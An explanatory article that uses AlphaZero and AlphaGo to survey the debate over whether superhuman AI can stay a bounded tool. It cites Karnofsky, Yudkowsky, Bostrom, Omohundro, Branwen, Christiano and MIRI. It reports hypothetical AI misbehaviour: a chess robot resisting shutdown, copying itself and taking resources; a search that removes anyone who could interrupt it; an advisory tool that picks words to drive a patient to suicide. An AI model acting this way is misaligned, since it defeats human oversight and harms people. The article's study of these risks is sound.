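# AlphaZero in the debate over whether superhuman AI can stay a bounded tool

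## What is AlphaZero, and why is it cited in arguments about AI risk?

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced it in December 2017 and published a full account in the journal *Science* a year later. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play. After four hours of chess training, it was outplaying Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Chess programs had long since surpassed human players; IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997.

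People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI often cite AlphaZero because it plans better than any human but can only play the game it trained on. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, has proposed that even very powerful AI could take the form of limited services, and some optimistic writers see game-playing programs as early examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and other critics reply that a game leaves out the open world, where nobody has listed the possible actions and effects in advance. They think planning becomes dangerous there. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the program works.

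### How the program chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network that rates positions with a search that looks ahead (Silver, Hubert et al., *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018).

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, lists everything the programmers built into AlphaZero. The program is given the complete rules, which its search uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and score it. The layout of the network's inputs and outputs is based on the grid of the board. The programmers also chose a few other settings, such as a cap on the length of games. AlphaZero uses none of the hand-designed features, opening books or tables of solved endgames that Stockfish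 relies on.

For a position $s$, the network outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, a first estimate of how promising the move is. The number $v$ estimates the game's outcome for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, then runs many simulations from the position on the board, each following one line of play. At every step, a simulation favours moves with a high probability from the network, a high average value so far, and few previous visits, so that the search also tries neglected moves. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate enters the average of every move that led there. During training the program ran 800 simulations per move.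 In a match it plays the move that the simulations visited most often. Silver and colleagues trace the search in one position from a game against Stockfish, as the number of simulations rises from a hundred to a million. The search gave weight to pushing one pawn (c6), but the program finally pushed another (d5).

At the start of training the parameters are random, and so are the moves. The program plays both sides of a game, using the search for each move, and the rules then supply a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

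$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64; with a rating of 0.9 it would have been only 0.01. In the second term, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the term shrinks as the network's first guesses get closer to what the search found after looking ahead. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, and the search results then train the network further. For chess, training took about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. In the 2017 version, the program played 44 million games.

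AlphaZero's training rewards only the final result of each game, not capturing pieces or playing attractively. Training on that reward alone led it to give up pieces for an advantage many moves later, which grandmasters found striking.

### The match results

In one of two commonly cited sets of results, from the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. According to ChessBase's article *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, many chess followers complained that the match was unfair because AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" while DeepMind had crippled Stockfish.

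AlphaZero's 2018 match against Stockfish addressed much of this. They played 1,000 games at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the hardware used in the computer world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and in Go it won 61% against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero and Stockfish still ran on different kinds of hardware, with AlphaZero using four of Google's chips, so the match compared whole systems rather than algorithms alone.

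The two programs' search speeds matter more to the debate about planning than the match score. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero came out ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one ten-thousandth as many positions. Its skill comes mostly from how the network selects lines to examine, and little from how many positions it examines.

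DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The network that plays chess cannot play Go. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but each trained copy is narrow. Writers who cite AlphaZero as an example of generality are often referring to the method, while those who cite it as an example of narrowness are often referring to a trained copy.

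### The terms of the debate

*Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. AlphaZero plans when its search plays out a queen sacrifice and a quiet rook move and compares the resulting positions. If AlphaZero skipped the search and played whichever move its network rated most probable, it would still play chess but would no longer plan in this sense. Judging by DeepMind's tests on AlphaGo Zero, it would also play much worse.

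An *action space* is the set of all actions a system can take. For chess, Silver and colleagues encode it as an 8 × 8 × 73 block of numbers, or 4,672 possible moves. The 8 × 8 part identifies the square of the piece to move. The 73 covers the ways it can move: 56 queen-style moves (up to seven squares in eight directions), 8 knight moves, and 9 ways of promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. More than half of the 4,672 can never be legal because they run off the board, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. The block has no entries for actions outside the game, such as distracting the opponent or renting another computer.

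A *bounded task* is limited in scope, time and resources, and leaves nothing to gain after it ends. An example is a single game of chess on a fixed machine with a fixed clock. Becoming the strongest player in the world and staying the strongest is not a bounded task, because rivals will keep appearing and there is always more to do.

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the distinction between a tool and an agent to this debate in a 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A *tool* gives people information or plans and leaves the acting to them. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the driver to use or ignore. AlphaZero was a tool in 2018, when its analysis supplied commentary on the world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. An *agent* takes actions itself in pursuit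 of a goal, as AlphaZero does when it plays its own moves against Stockfish. The search is the same in both cases, but when AlphaZero acts as an agent, it plays its chosen move without a person deciding whether to use it.

A person who gets advice from an AI may not be able to check much of it. Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* with the example of Deep Blue advising a player to move a pawn or lose. If the player asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a human each time is not worthwhile.

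The last two terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For example, if AlphaZero were trained with the score reversed, so that the checkmated player received the +1, it should become superhuman at getting itself checkmated. Bostrom added that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and that giving a very capable system a particular goal might be hard in practice.

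*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different goals make the same subgoals useful, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Its best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot, though not one like AlphaZero. The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that such a robot, if built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasoned that a machine can't play chess when it is turned off, so one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

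AlphaZero does none of this, though a small-scale version of convergence appears in its chess games. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of them, AlphaZero keeps its own pieces mobile and restricts its opponent's. Mobility helps with nearly any plan for winning, and the program learned to favor it without being instructed to.

### Three claims that one program is made to support

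Writers use AlphaZero to argue that a narrow system can plan at a superhuman level, that powerful future systems will also be narrow, and that a planner is safe because it is narrow. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

AlphaZero alone is enough to show that a narrow system can plan at a superhuman level. Critics of the optimists have no reason to deny this. Bostrom himself accepted in 2012 that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". But the example doesn't show how much of the world resembles chess. AlphaZero has an exact simulator of its domain, both players see the whole board, and the result is indisputable. It could practise on tens of millions of games because a game takes very few resources to play and a loss harms nobody.

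AlphaZero gives much less support to the forecast that future powerful systems will be narrow. One narrow success does not show what developers will build next, and DeepMind's researchers regarded the narrowness as a defect. In *AlphaZero*, the company's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) complained that AI systems could master specific skills and still fail on "even slightly modified tasks". They called AlphaZero a step towards overcoming this, on the way to general-purpose learning systems. Anyone who expects narrow systems to prevail therefore needs a reason why customers or engineers would prefer them. Drexler's reason is that no single job needs every ability at once, so customers would have little cause to pay for a riskier agent that had them all.

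Most of the later argument depends on the claim about safety. A blogger for Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, defended it in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a reply to Omohundro. The blogger argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search that space more thoroughly but never gives it a reason to step outside, because doing so is not among its options. This seems right as a description of AlphaZero, since a thousand times more hardware would let it search deeper lines of chess.

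The blogger then concedes that we should expect a chess player to find the tactics Omohundro feared if it can act outside the game. A military drone that has learned chess, for example, might well shoot its opponent. Omohundro's robot is already such a player, because it can break into other computers. So the two writers are describing different machines, and both could be right about their own. They disagree about which machine is the better guide to the systems people will want to build.

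AlphaZero is also hard to use as evidence for the safety claim because it is narrow in several ways at once. Its only actions are chess moves, it predicts only board positions, and the result it trains for is settled when the game ends. Any of these limits might be what keeps it harmless, and since AlphaZero always has all three, engineers cannot learn from its record which ones a more useful system could safely give up. For example, a program that only gives advice on real problems still has a small set of outputs, but it has to predict a world with people in it.

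### The main exchanges, by date

- 2012: Karnofsky proposes "tool AI" as a safer alternative to agents, and Yudkowsky replies. Bostrom publishes his two theses in the same year.
- 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero in October and the AlphaZero preprint in December. Yudkowsky takes up AlphaGo Zero as evidence in an older dispute about how fast AI could improve.
- 2019: Drexler sets out "comprehensive AI services", a model in which many separate services together cover every task, in *Reframing Superintelligence*.
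- 2021: The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes long conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, among them Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. One of the subjects is whether AI could do very valuable work without planning of a dangerous kind.
- 2025 and later: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate their case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then AI companies are selling agents that write code and operate computers, and both sides can argue from planners that work outside a game.

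## Does AlphaGo show that tools turn into agents?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tools and agents in 2012, before AlphaGo existed. DeepMind's program beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The essayist Gwern Branwen then used AlphaGo as one of his examples in arguing that tools will give way to agents. On the other side, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later cited AlphaZero as a sign that strong planners need not be as alien as Yudkowsky had expected.

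### The 2012 exchange

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent using two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, showing the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. The agent instead executes A.

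Karnofsky's argument depends on programmers being able to write a program's calculation separately from the step that acts on the result, so that they can leave that step out. He thought this was possible for practically all existing software and, with less confidence, for intelligence in general, since considering and scoring options comes before acting on any of them. The tool has no instruction to bring about a high value of P, the parameter it uses to score options. He therefore called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something, and saw no reason to expect it to mislead its users. He also thought a very capable tool could help with research on safe agents, because people could use it to see what an agent with a given goal would do before they ran one.

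Game programs play a small part in Karnofsky's argument. His main example is Google Maps, and he mentions the chess engine Rybka only in a list of software that can run as a tool. He spends a little longer on Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson acted as an agent on television, but it could as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores and let someone else speak.

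In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used other games, including Deep Blue's chess, where a player cannot check the program's advice, and the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out where a sequence of turns on the cube will lead, but it took about 30 years after the puzzle appeared to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. Researchers had to study the structure of the problem and write new code that used it. Karnofsky had sketched a tool that loops through every possible action, predicts each outcome and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program could do this for a hard problem. A real program would need shortcuts, and the plan it found would depend on those shortcuts as well as on how it scored outcomes. To beat humans at hard problems in general, it would also have to do original research like that on the cube, which would make it much stranger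 than a program that calculates and displays an answer.

His other objection concerns the report to the user. One of Karnofsky's readers, Viliam_Bur, imagined a patient asking a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. Yudkowsky added that if the tool were scored on how good the outcome is instead of on accuracy, a false statement might score better. In either case the program selects its words for their effect on the reader, so its advice is itself an action.

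This objection is strong against a tool that picks its explanations by predicting how people will respond, but much weaker against one that displays its results in a fixed format. Chess engines print a score and a line of moves in a format the programmers chose in advance. Karnofsky said in the comments that he had a fixed display in mind. Yudkowsky's point about checking still applies, because a user may learn almost nothing about why a plan works from a fixed display of a very long calculation.

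A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply thought both men had missed something. A chess program runs a simple, fixed search over a narrow representation of the world, the board. A system that carries out long research, has new ideas and writes programs to test them would be both more useful and riskier, even if it only gave advice.

### Bostrom on what a search might find

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the danger comes from the calculation itself. Programmers of ordinary software work out how to solve a problem and then write down the solution, but with a powerful search they write only a test for success and let the machine find something that passes. The result may pass the test in a way that nobody intended.

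Bostrom illustrated this with an experiment in evolving electronic circuits. The researchers used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor it would normally need. The program found a design that seemed as if it should not work. The circuit turned out to be acting as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers that nobody had considered part of the problem.

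Bostrom also worried that a tool could start behaving like an agent during its search, though nobody had designed it as one. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, including where to look first, what data to collect and how to use its computing power. If it ranks these plans only by how likely they are to produce a solution, it might find one that begins by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the work. Bostrom's conclusion was almost the opposite of Karnofsky's. If agent-like behaviour may emerge anyway, it could be safer to build an agent deliberately, with its goals clearly separated from its beliefs, so that people can predict what it will try to do.

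*Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources available to its owner. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest of them, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. The owner still has to accept this advice, whereas in Bostrom's case nobody is consulted.

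AlphaGo's search finds moves that its makers would not have thought of. But the test for success in Go is complete, since a strange move that wins is exactly what DeepMind asked for, and the simulator contains nothing like the nearby computers. AlphaGo also doesn't plan its search in Bostrom's sense. A fixed formula picks each line to examine, the clock or a preset number of simulations ends the search, and getting more hardware is not among the options it compares. AlphaGo is therefore a powerful search with neither of the features that worried Bostrom, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about how searches with those features would behave.

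### Branwen's argument that agents will win

Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and machine learning, posted *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 and later revised it. The "want" is figurative, since his claim is mostly about the people who build and use AI. He argues that those who rely on tools will fall behind those who use agents, so a world whose safety depends on everybody sticking to tools is unstable.

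Part of the reason is speed and cost. Someone has to read a tool's advice and carry it out, and as the software improves, that person becomes the slowest part of the process and eventually the part that makes the most mistakes. Google made the change this argument predicts in its data centre cooling. In 2016 an AI system recommended settings for staff to apply, and by 2018 a newer version applied them itself, though operators could take back control.

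Yudkowsky had already largely made that point with his trading programs. Branwen's more original argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. A learning system faces many choices that do not look like actions, such as how long to spend on a question before answering or which part of an image to look at first. During training, it could choose which example to study next and how far to adjust its parameters, and someone or something has to choose the network's design. It could also make choices closer to ordinary actions, such as which web page to fetch or which experiment to run. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its choices, can teach it to make all of these well. If so, an AI that makes no such choices will be worse even at pure prediction, where a tool was supposed to be just as good.

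AlphaGo supports this second part of the argument, since the search that makes it so much stronger consists of choosing which continuations to examine. Each simulation takes computing time and yields knowledge.

The argument is weakest where it uses the word "action" for very different things. Karnofsky could accept everything about choosing what to compute and count it as part of the calculation, the tool's first step. Fetching a web page is different, and running an experiment on a living person is much more so. Branwen's argument depends on developers who allow the harmless choices going on to allow the others because they are profitable. That may well be a good forecast, and AI companies have since moved from selling systems that answer questions to selling agents that do work. But AlphaGo can only be evidence about harmless choices, because everything it needs to know about Go can be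 computed from the rules.

### What the AlphaGo Zero ratings measure

The best data on this question come from AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament between several versions of the program, with five seconds per move. The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network on its own, which played the move it gave the highest probability, without any search.

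| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Elo ratings turn differences in strength into expected results. If a player is $d$ points behind an opponent, the usual formula gives its chance of winning as

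$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

A player who is 200 points behind should win about a quarter of the games. The network alone is 2,130 points behind the network with search, so it should win about one game in 200,000. That figure is not a literal prediction, since it extrapolates far beyond any match that DeepMind could have played. Still, the gap is wider than the one between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten a professional two years earlier.

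However, the network alone still played well. It was rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, so it should win about three in eight of their games, even though AlphaGo Fan used search and the network evaluated each position only once. Evidently, a system can have a great deal of skill at Go without looking ahead when it plays.

That skill still came from planning. Like AlphaZero after it, AlphaGo Zero learned to match its first guesses to the results of its search, which ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes a way of choosing moves and returns a better one. The network is in part a compressed record of millions of earlier searches. The rating of 3,055 therefore already reflects planning done during training, and the gap of 2,130 understates planning's total contribution.

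The 2,130-point gap may overstate the value of looking ahead, because some of it may come from using the network's estimate of who will win. The search used that estimate along with the network's move probabilities, while the player without search used only the probabilities. A player that looked one move ahead and picked the position with the best estimate would fall somewhere in between, but DeepMind's tournament did not include one.

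Even with these adjustments, the result is strong evidence that planning is valuable in Go, but it isn't evidence about whether an agent is better than a tool. Both of AlphaGo Zero's players were agents, so the tournament varied the amount of planning and held acting constant. If both had been tools that only displayed their moves to a person, the one with search would still have found moves at the 5,185 Elo level. In Karnofsky's terms, the entire gap in strength comes from the calculation step.

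Another experiment in the paper bears more directly on Branwen's claim about learning. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting human moves and the winners of professional games. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, beat the human-trained version within the first 24 hours of training. Learning from its own games worked better than learning from human ones, which is what Branwen would expect of a system that generates its own data. DeepMind (2017) also reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

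Practice games of Go are quick and harmless, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in about three days. A system that learned medicine by trial and error, however, would have to experiment on patients. Collecting its own data would still help it learn, but there would also be good reason to have a person approve each experiment, as Karnofsky proposed.

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows how little a human in the loop may add. Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, so a person carried out every action. This was hardly a safeguard, since his job was to copy the moves, and overruling any of them would probably have made the program weaker. Only pride was at stake in Go, but someone who approves medical or military plans that he cannot judge would be in much the same position as Huang. This seems to be AlphaGo's strongest contribution to the case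 against tools, though it supports Yudkowsky's old point about checking an AI's plans more than the claim that tools turn into agents.

### Christiano's opposite reading

Christiano's argument goes back to a comment Yudkowsky wrote under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had tried to make his proposal more exact by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so Karnofsky asked readers to imagine a workable approximation. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

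Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do this even in principle. It maximises a function of its own sensory data, so its users could not give it a goal about the outside world. Its internal models might also contain nothing that corresponds to "patient" or "house". He doubted that an AI with "an alien, superhuman planning algorithm" could advise people without reasoning about which statements they would understand. He thought a planning oracle whose thoughts humans could read was conceivable but would "at the least be hard". Even the question "what will be its effect?" is difficult to answer, since every plan has countless effects and the user wants to hear about the important ones. A plan that rescues someone's grandmother from a burning house may destroy her music collection, and the AI has to recognise that this is worth mentioning.

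Ten years later, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger defended the record of Yudkowsky's institute, citing AlphaZero as confirmation that AI could go far beyond human ability. Christiano replied in the comments with the passage on planning oracles and used AlphaZero for the opposite purpose.

Christiano argued that the passage made two things sound much harder than they had turned out to be. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had already learned enough about what people care about to mention the music collection. And the superhuman planners that existed did not fit the description of something alien. Some were simple algorithms written by people, as in AlphaZero, and others were networks trained largely to reproduce the results of such algorithms. He saw no reason why that training should make it harder for the networks to express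 their views in ordinary language. He did not consider the matter settled, but thought each year in which AI developed this way should count against Yudkowsky's view.

AlphaZero is an awkward example here, as Christiano recognised. Its search algorithm is simple, but the judgments that guide the search are spread over a large network, and the program cannot explain why it chose a move. A critic could fairly describe it as a planner that cannot explain its plans. Christiano therefore asked Soares whether he thought this inability was fundamentally hard to overcome, so that it would be difficult to train a system like AlphaZero to explain the consequences of its actions. Experiments could answer that question, which makes it more useful than either side's use of the example.

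Soares did not take up that bet directly. He agreed that GPT-3 could handle the burning house, and conceded that Christiano's view had predicted the steady progress of language models somewhat better than his own. But he did not think the models' explanations were the important kind, and he expected things to change before AI became dangerous. His examples of a harder test were engineering and programming problems that require understanding how a whole system behaves. He doubted that an AI could explain the solutions to those before it was close to doing the engineering itself. Another commenter made a similar point about scale, saying that a robot can explain why it will put a red block on a blue cylinder, but an honest explanation of the best tax policy might not fit into sentences.

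Christiano's argument holds up well against the wording of the 2012 passage, but less well as a forecast about planners in general. GPT-3 could describe consequences that people care about, and AlphaZero could plan better than any person, but they were separate systems, trained separately, and Yudkowsky's concern was a single system that does both.

### Tool AI proposals since 2025

The idea has returned as a policy proposal, with a changed meaning. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he wants governments to prevent that combination while industry develops powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His measures include limits on the computing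 power used to train and run AI, and stricter legal liability for developers of the riskiest systems. These limits are in effect an answer to Branwen. If agents do outcompete tools, developers will not keep choosing tools voluntarily, so the law has to require it.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, has campaigned for the same alternative. He and Aguirre point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's narrow system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Tegmark has also cited self-driving cars, provided that engineers can offer very strong guarantees of control. By Karnofsky's definition a self-driving car is an agent, since it steers without a person approving each move. For Tegmark, "tool" means something closer to "controllable and built for a specific purpose", which would include an AlphaZero that plays its own moves. This newer usage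 is also closer to Drexler's comprehensive AI services, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrated with two separate AIs, Google Translate and AlphaGo.

Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaFold is not a planner, because it predicts protein structures and does not compare actions. It shows that a narrow system can be extremely valuable in science, which AlphaGo could not show, but it leaves open whether a narrow planner can be both valuable and safe outside a game.

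*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be general and very capable but have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

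AlphaGo Zero suggests a difficulty for any scheme that relies on pure predictors. Its network only rates moves and positions, and a short loop of ordinary search code turns it into a far stronger planner. Someone with access to a good enough predictor of the real world could write a similar loop that lists some actions, uses the predictor to estimate what would follow from each, keeps the best and repeats. This would give them a planner without changing the predictor, so a rule that allowed predictors and restricted planners would have to cover the added code as well as the network.

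## Does a chess program have a goal?

People on both sides of the debate over whether AI can stay a tool mostly agree that AlphaGo plans, but they disagree about whether a program that plans also has a goal. The answer affects what game-playing programs can show about AI risk. If a chess program pursues victory and is harmless only because it lacks the ability to do harm, engineers should worry about giving a similar system more capabilities. If it pursues nothing, its skill is poor evidence about what a more capable system would pursue.

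### Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour

*The Problem* claims that chess programs have goals. It introduces the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which posted it on its website in February 2025 and that August on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. They argue in part that such an AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, meaning that it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. They do not claim that it would have feelings or human-like desires.

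Their example of an existing system that behaves this way is a chess program: "Stockfish has a clear goal, and it consistently and relentlessly pursues this goal." An opponent cannot get it to go easy out of mercy or fairness. If one plan is blocked, Stockfish immediately finds another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves ahead.

The argument then moves from chess to long projects. Plans often go wrong, so a system that completes a large engineering project must be good at getting around obstacles and disposed to keep doing so. MIRI thinks this explains why ChatGPT seemed to have no goals and was bad at long tasks. A system with both the skill and the disposition would treat people who try to switch it off or change its goal as more obstacles.

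### Many objectives, the same chess

A LessWrong user objects in *Chess bots do not have goals* that "trying to win" poorly describes what these programs do. A trained program gets no reward for winning. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it does not claim the game or cheat in return. It does not set traps for weak players, try to frustrate human ones, or look for more games to win. The poster adds that deeper networks or longer training would not change this, because training does not reward such behaviour.

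The more general argument is about what training can distinguish. Let $D$ be the set of situations that the program can meet in training, here the legal positions and moves of chess, and let $U$ and $U'$ be two possible objectives. If

$$U(x) = U'(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D,$$

then both objectives lead to the same games, and no amount of chess will tell them apart. Suppose one program aims to win this game by legal moves, another aims to have the computer record a win, and a third aims to win as many games as possible this year. With a fixed clock and only legal moves available, all three should play the same chess. They would behave very differently if they could edit files or send email. According to the poster, few of the objectives that fit the chess amount to "trying to win" in the real world, and training has no mechanism for picking those few. Any part of the network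 that modelled the world outside the board would even be a waste, since it could have been evaluating chess moves.

The poster's examples vary in strength. The lack of reward after training proves little, because AlphaZero's search compares likely results at every move whether or not anyone rewards it. The examples of illegal moves and of not seeking new games are ambiguous. A program with no information about its opponent's conduct and no way to ask for a game would behave the same way even if it wanted to win as much as any human player. AlphaZero's failure to set traps for weak opponents is a stronger example, since setting traps takes only legal moves. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so its estimates are about results against an equally strong player, and even on the board it aims at something slightly different from beating its actual opponent.

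MIRI accepts that training does not fix a goal precisely. Its researchers argue that trained systems end up pursuing unpredictable substitutes for their training targets, and compare this to people's taste for sweet food, which once guided our ancestors to good nutrition and now leads people to eat junk food. The poster expects an AI's behaviour outside training to fit no simple goal, whereas MIRI expects it to fit a goal that nobody chose. MIRI's reason is the argument about long projects, which applies to systems that carry out long and varied tasks but not to Stockfish.

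### A MIRI employee's answer

A commenter named Brendan suggested that the poster had misread the example. Brendan took MIRI to be predicting that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish would become a superintelligence. The poster was not persuaded, and believed that Yudkowsky and many others think that "with enough optimization, even a chess bot should become dangerous". A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that Brendan was right and that they had never heard anyone express this belief.

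The poster's impression is understandable, though, since the blogger at Responsible Intelligent Systems also read Omohundro's warning about a chess robot as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have". The employee guessed that anyone who called a chess bot dangerous would be stretching "chess bot" to include something like ChatGPT, which can play chess but was trained very differently.

The employee described the chess example as an existence proof, meaning that it shows only that something is possible. It is a response to people who say that AI will never beat humans at a cognitive task or never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. The poster doubted that any reasonable person holds either view. The employee said that members of the general public, for whom MIRI wrote the text, raise these objections very often.

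Chess refutes the first of those objections, but it is less clearly an answer to the second. Stockfish never drops its goal during a long game, though it has no alternative, since it never receives a distraction or an appeal for mercy that it could act on. A system that could do many other things and still kept working towards one outcome would be a much better example of persistence.

The employee wrote that chess systems are safe, whether or not they pursue goals, because "they have a very small action space". People can list every possible output of such a system in advance and check that none is dangerous, which would be easy for AlphaZero's 4,672 encoded moves. A general system has too many possible outputs, and might produce them in too many different settings, for anyone to check by hand.

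The number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, far fewer than AlphaZero has moves, but someone can type a sequence of them that forms a computer virus or a ransom note. Chess moves stay harmless in any order because they can only change the position on the board. The employee's check therefore works when people can also see that the outputs remain harmless in combination.

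On reflection, the poster also rejected the number of outputs as the criterion and proposed the narrowness of the training environment instead. A language model trained to play chess might become very good at it, but the poster expected it to acquire no preference for chess or desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward them. The two came closer to agreeing about theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs. The poster thought a prover could be safe and still useful, perhaps even for research on making general agents safe. The employee guessed that the vast majority of provers are basically safe even under strong optimisation, though some ways of building one might be risky.

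Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "goal". The poster complained that MIRI uses it about 80 times without defining it. MIRI does define goal-oriented behaviour, but its definition refers to changing "the world", and Stockfish changes only a chess position. The poster held that a system has a goal when a simple description predicts its choices. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well, but fails once the choices include anything other than chess moves.

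### Could AlphaZero become a general agent?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (*AI & Society*, 2020), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg drew on the philosophy of action to argue that AlphaZero could not turn itself into a general agent, one able to act in many different kinds of situation.

They start from the belief–desire model, often associated with David Hume, in which an action requires both a belief about the world and a desire to change it. Improving an agent's beliefs does not give it a desire, just as a better map does not give a traveller a destination. On their account, neither beliefs nor desires require consciousness. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so, including a thermostat. To desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

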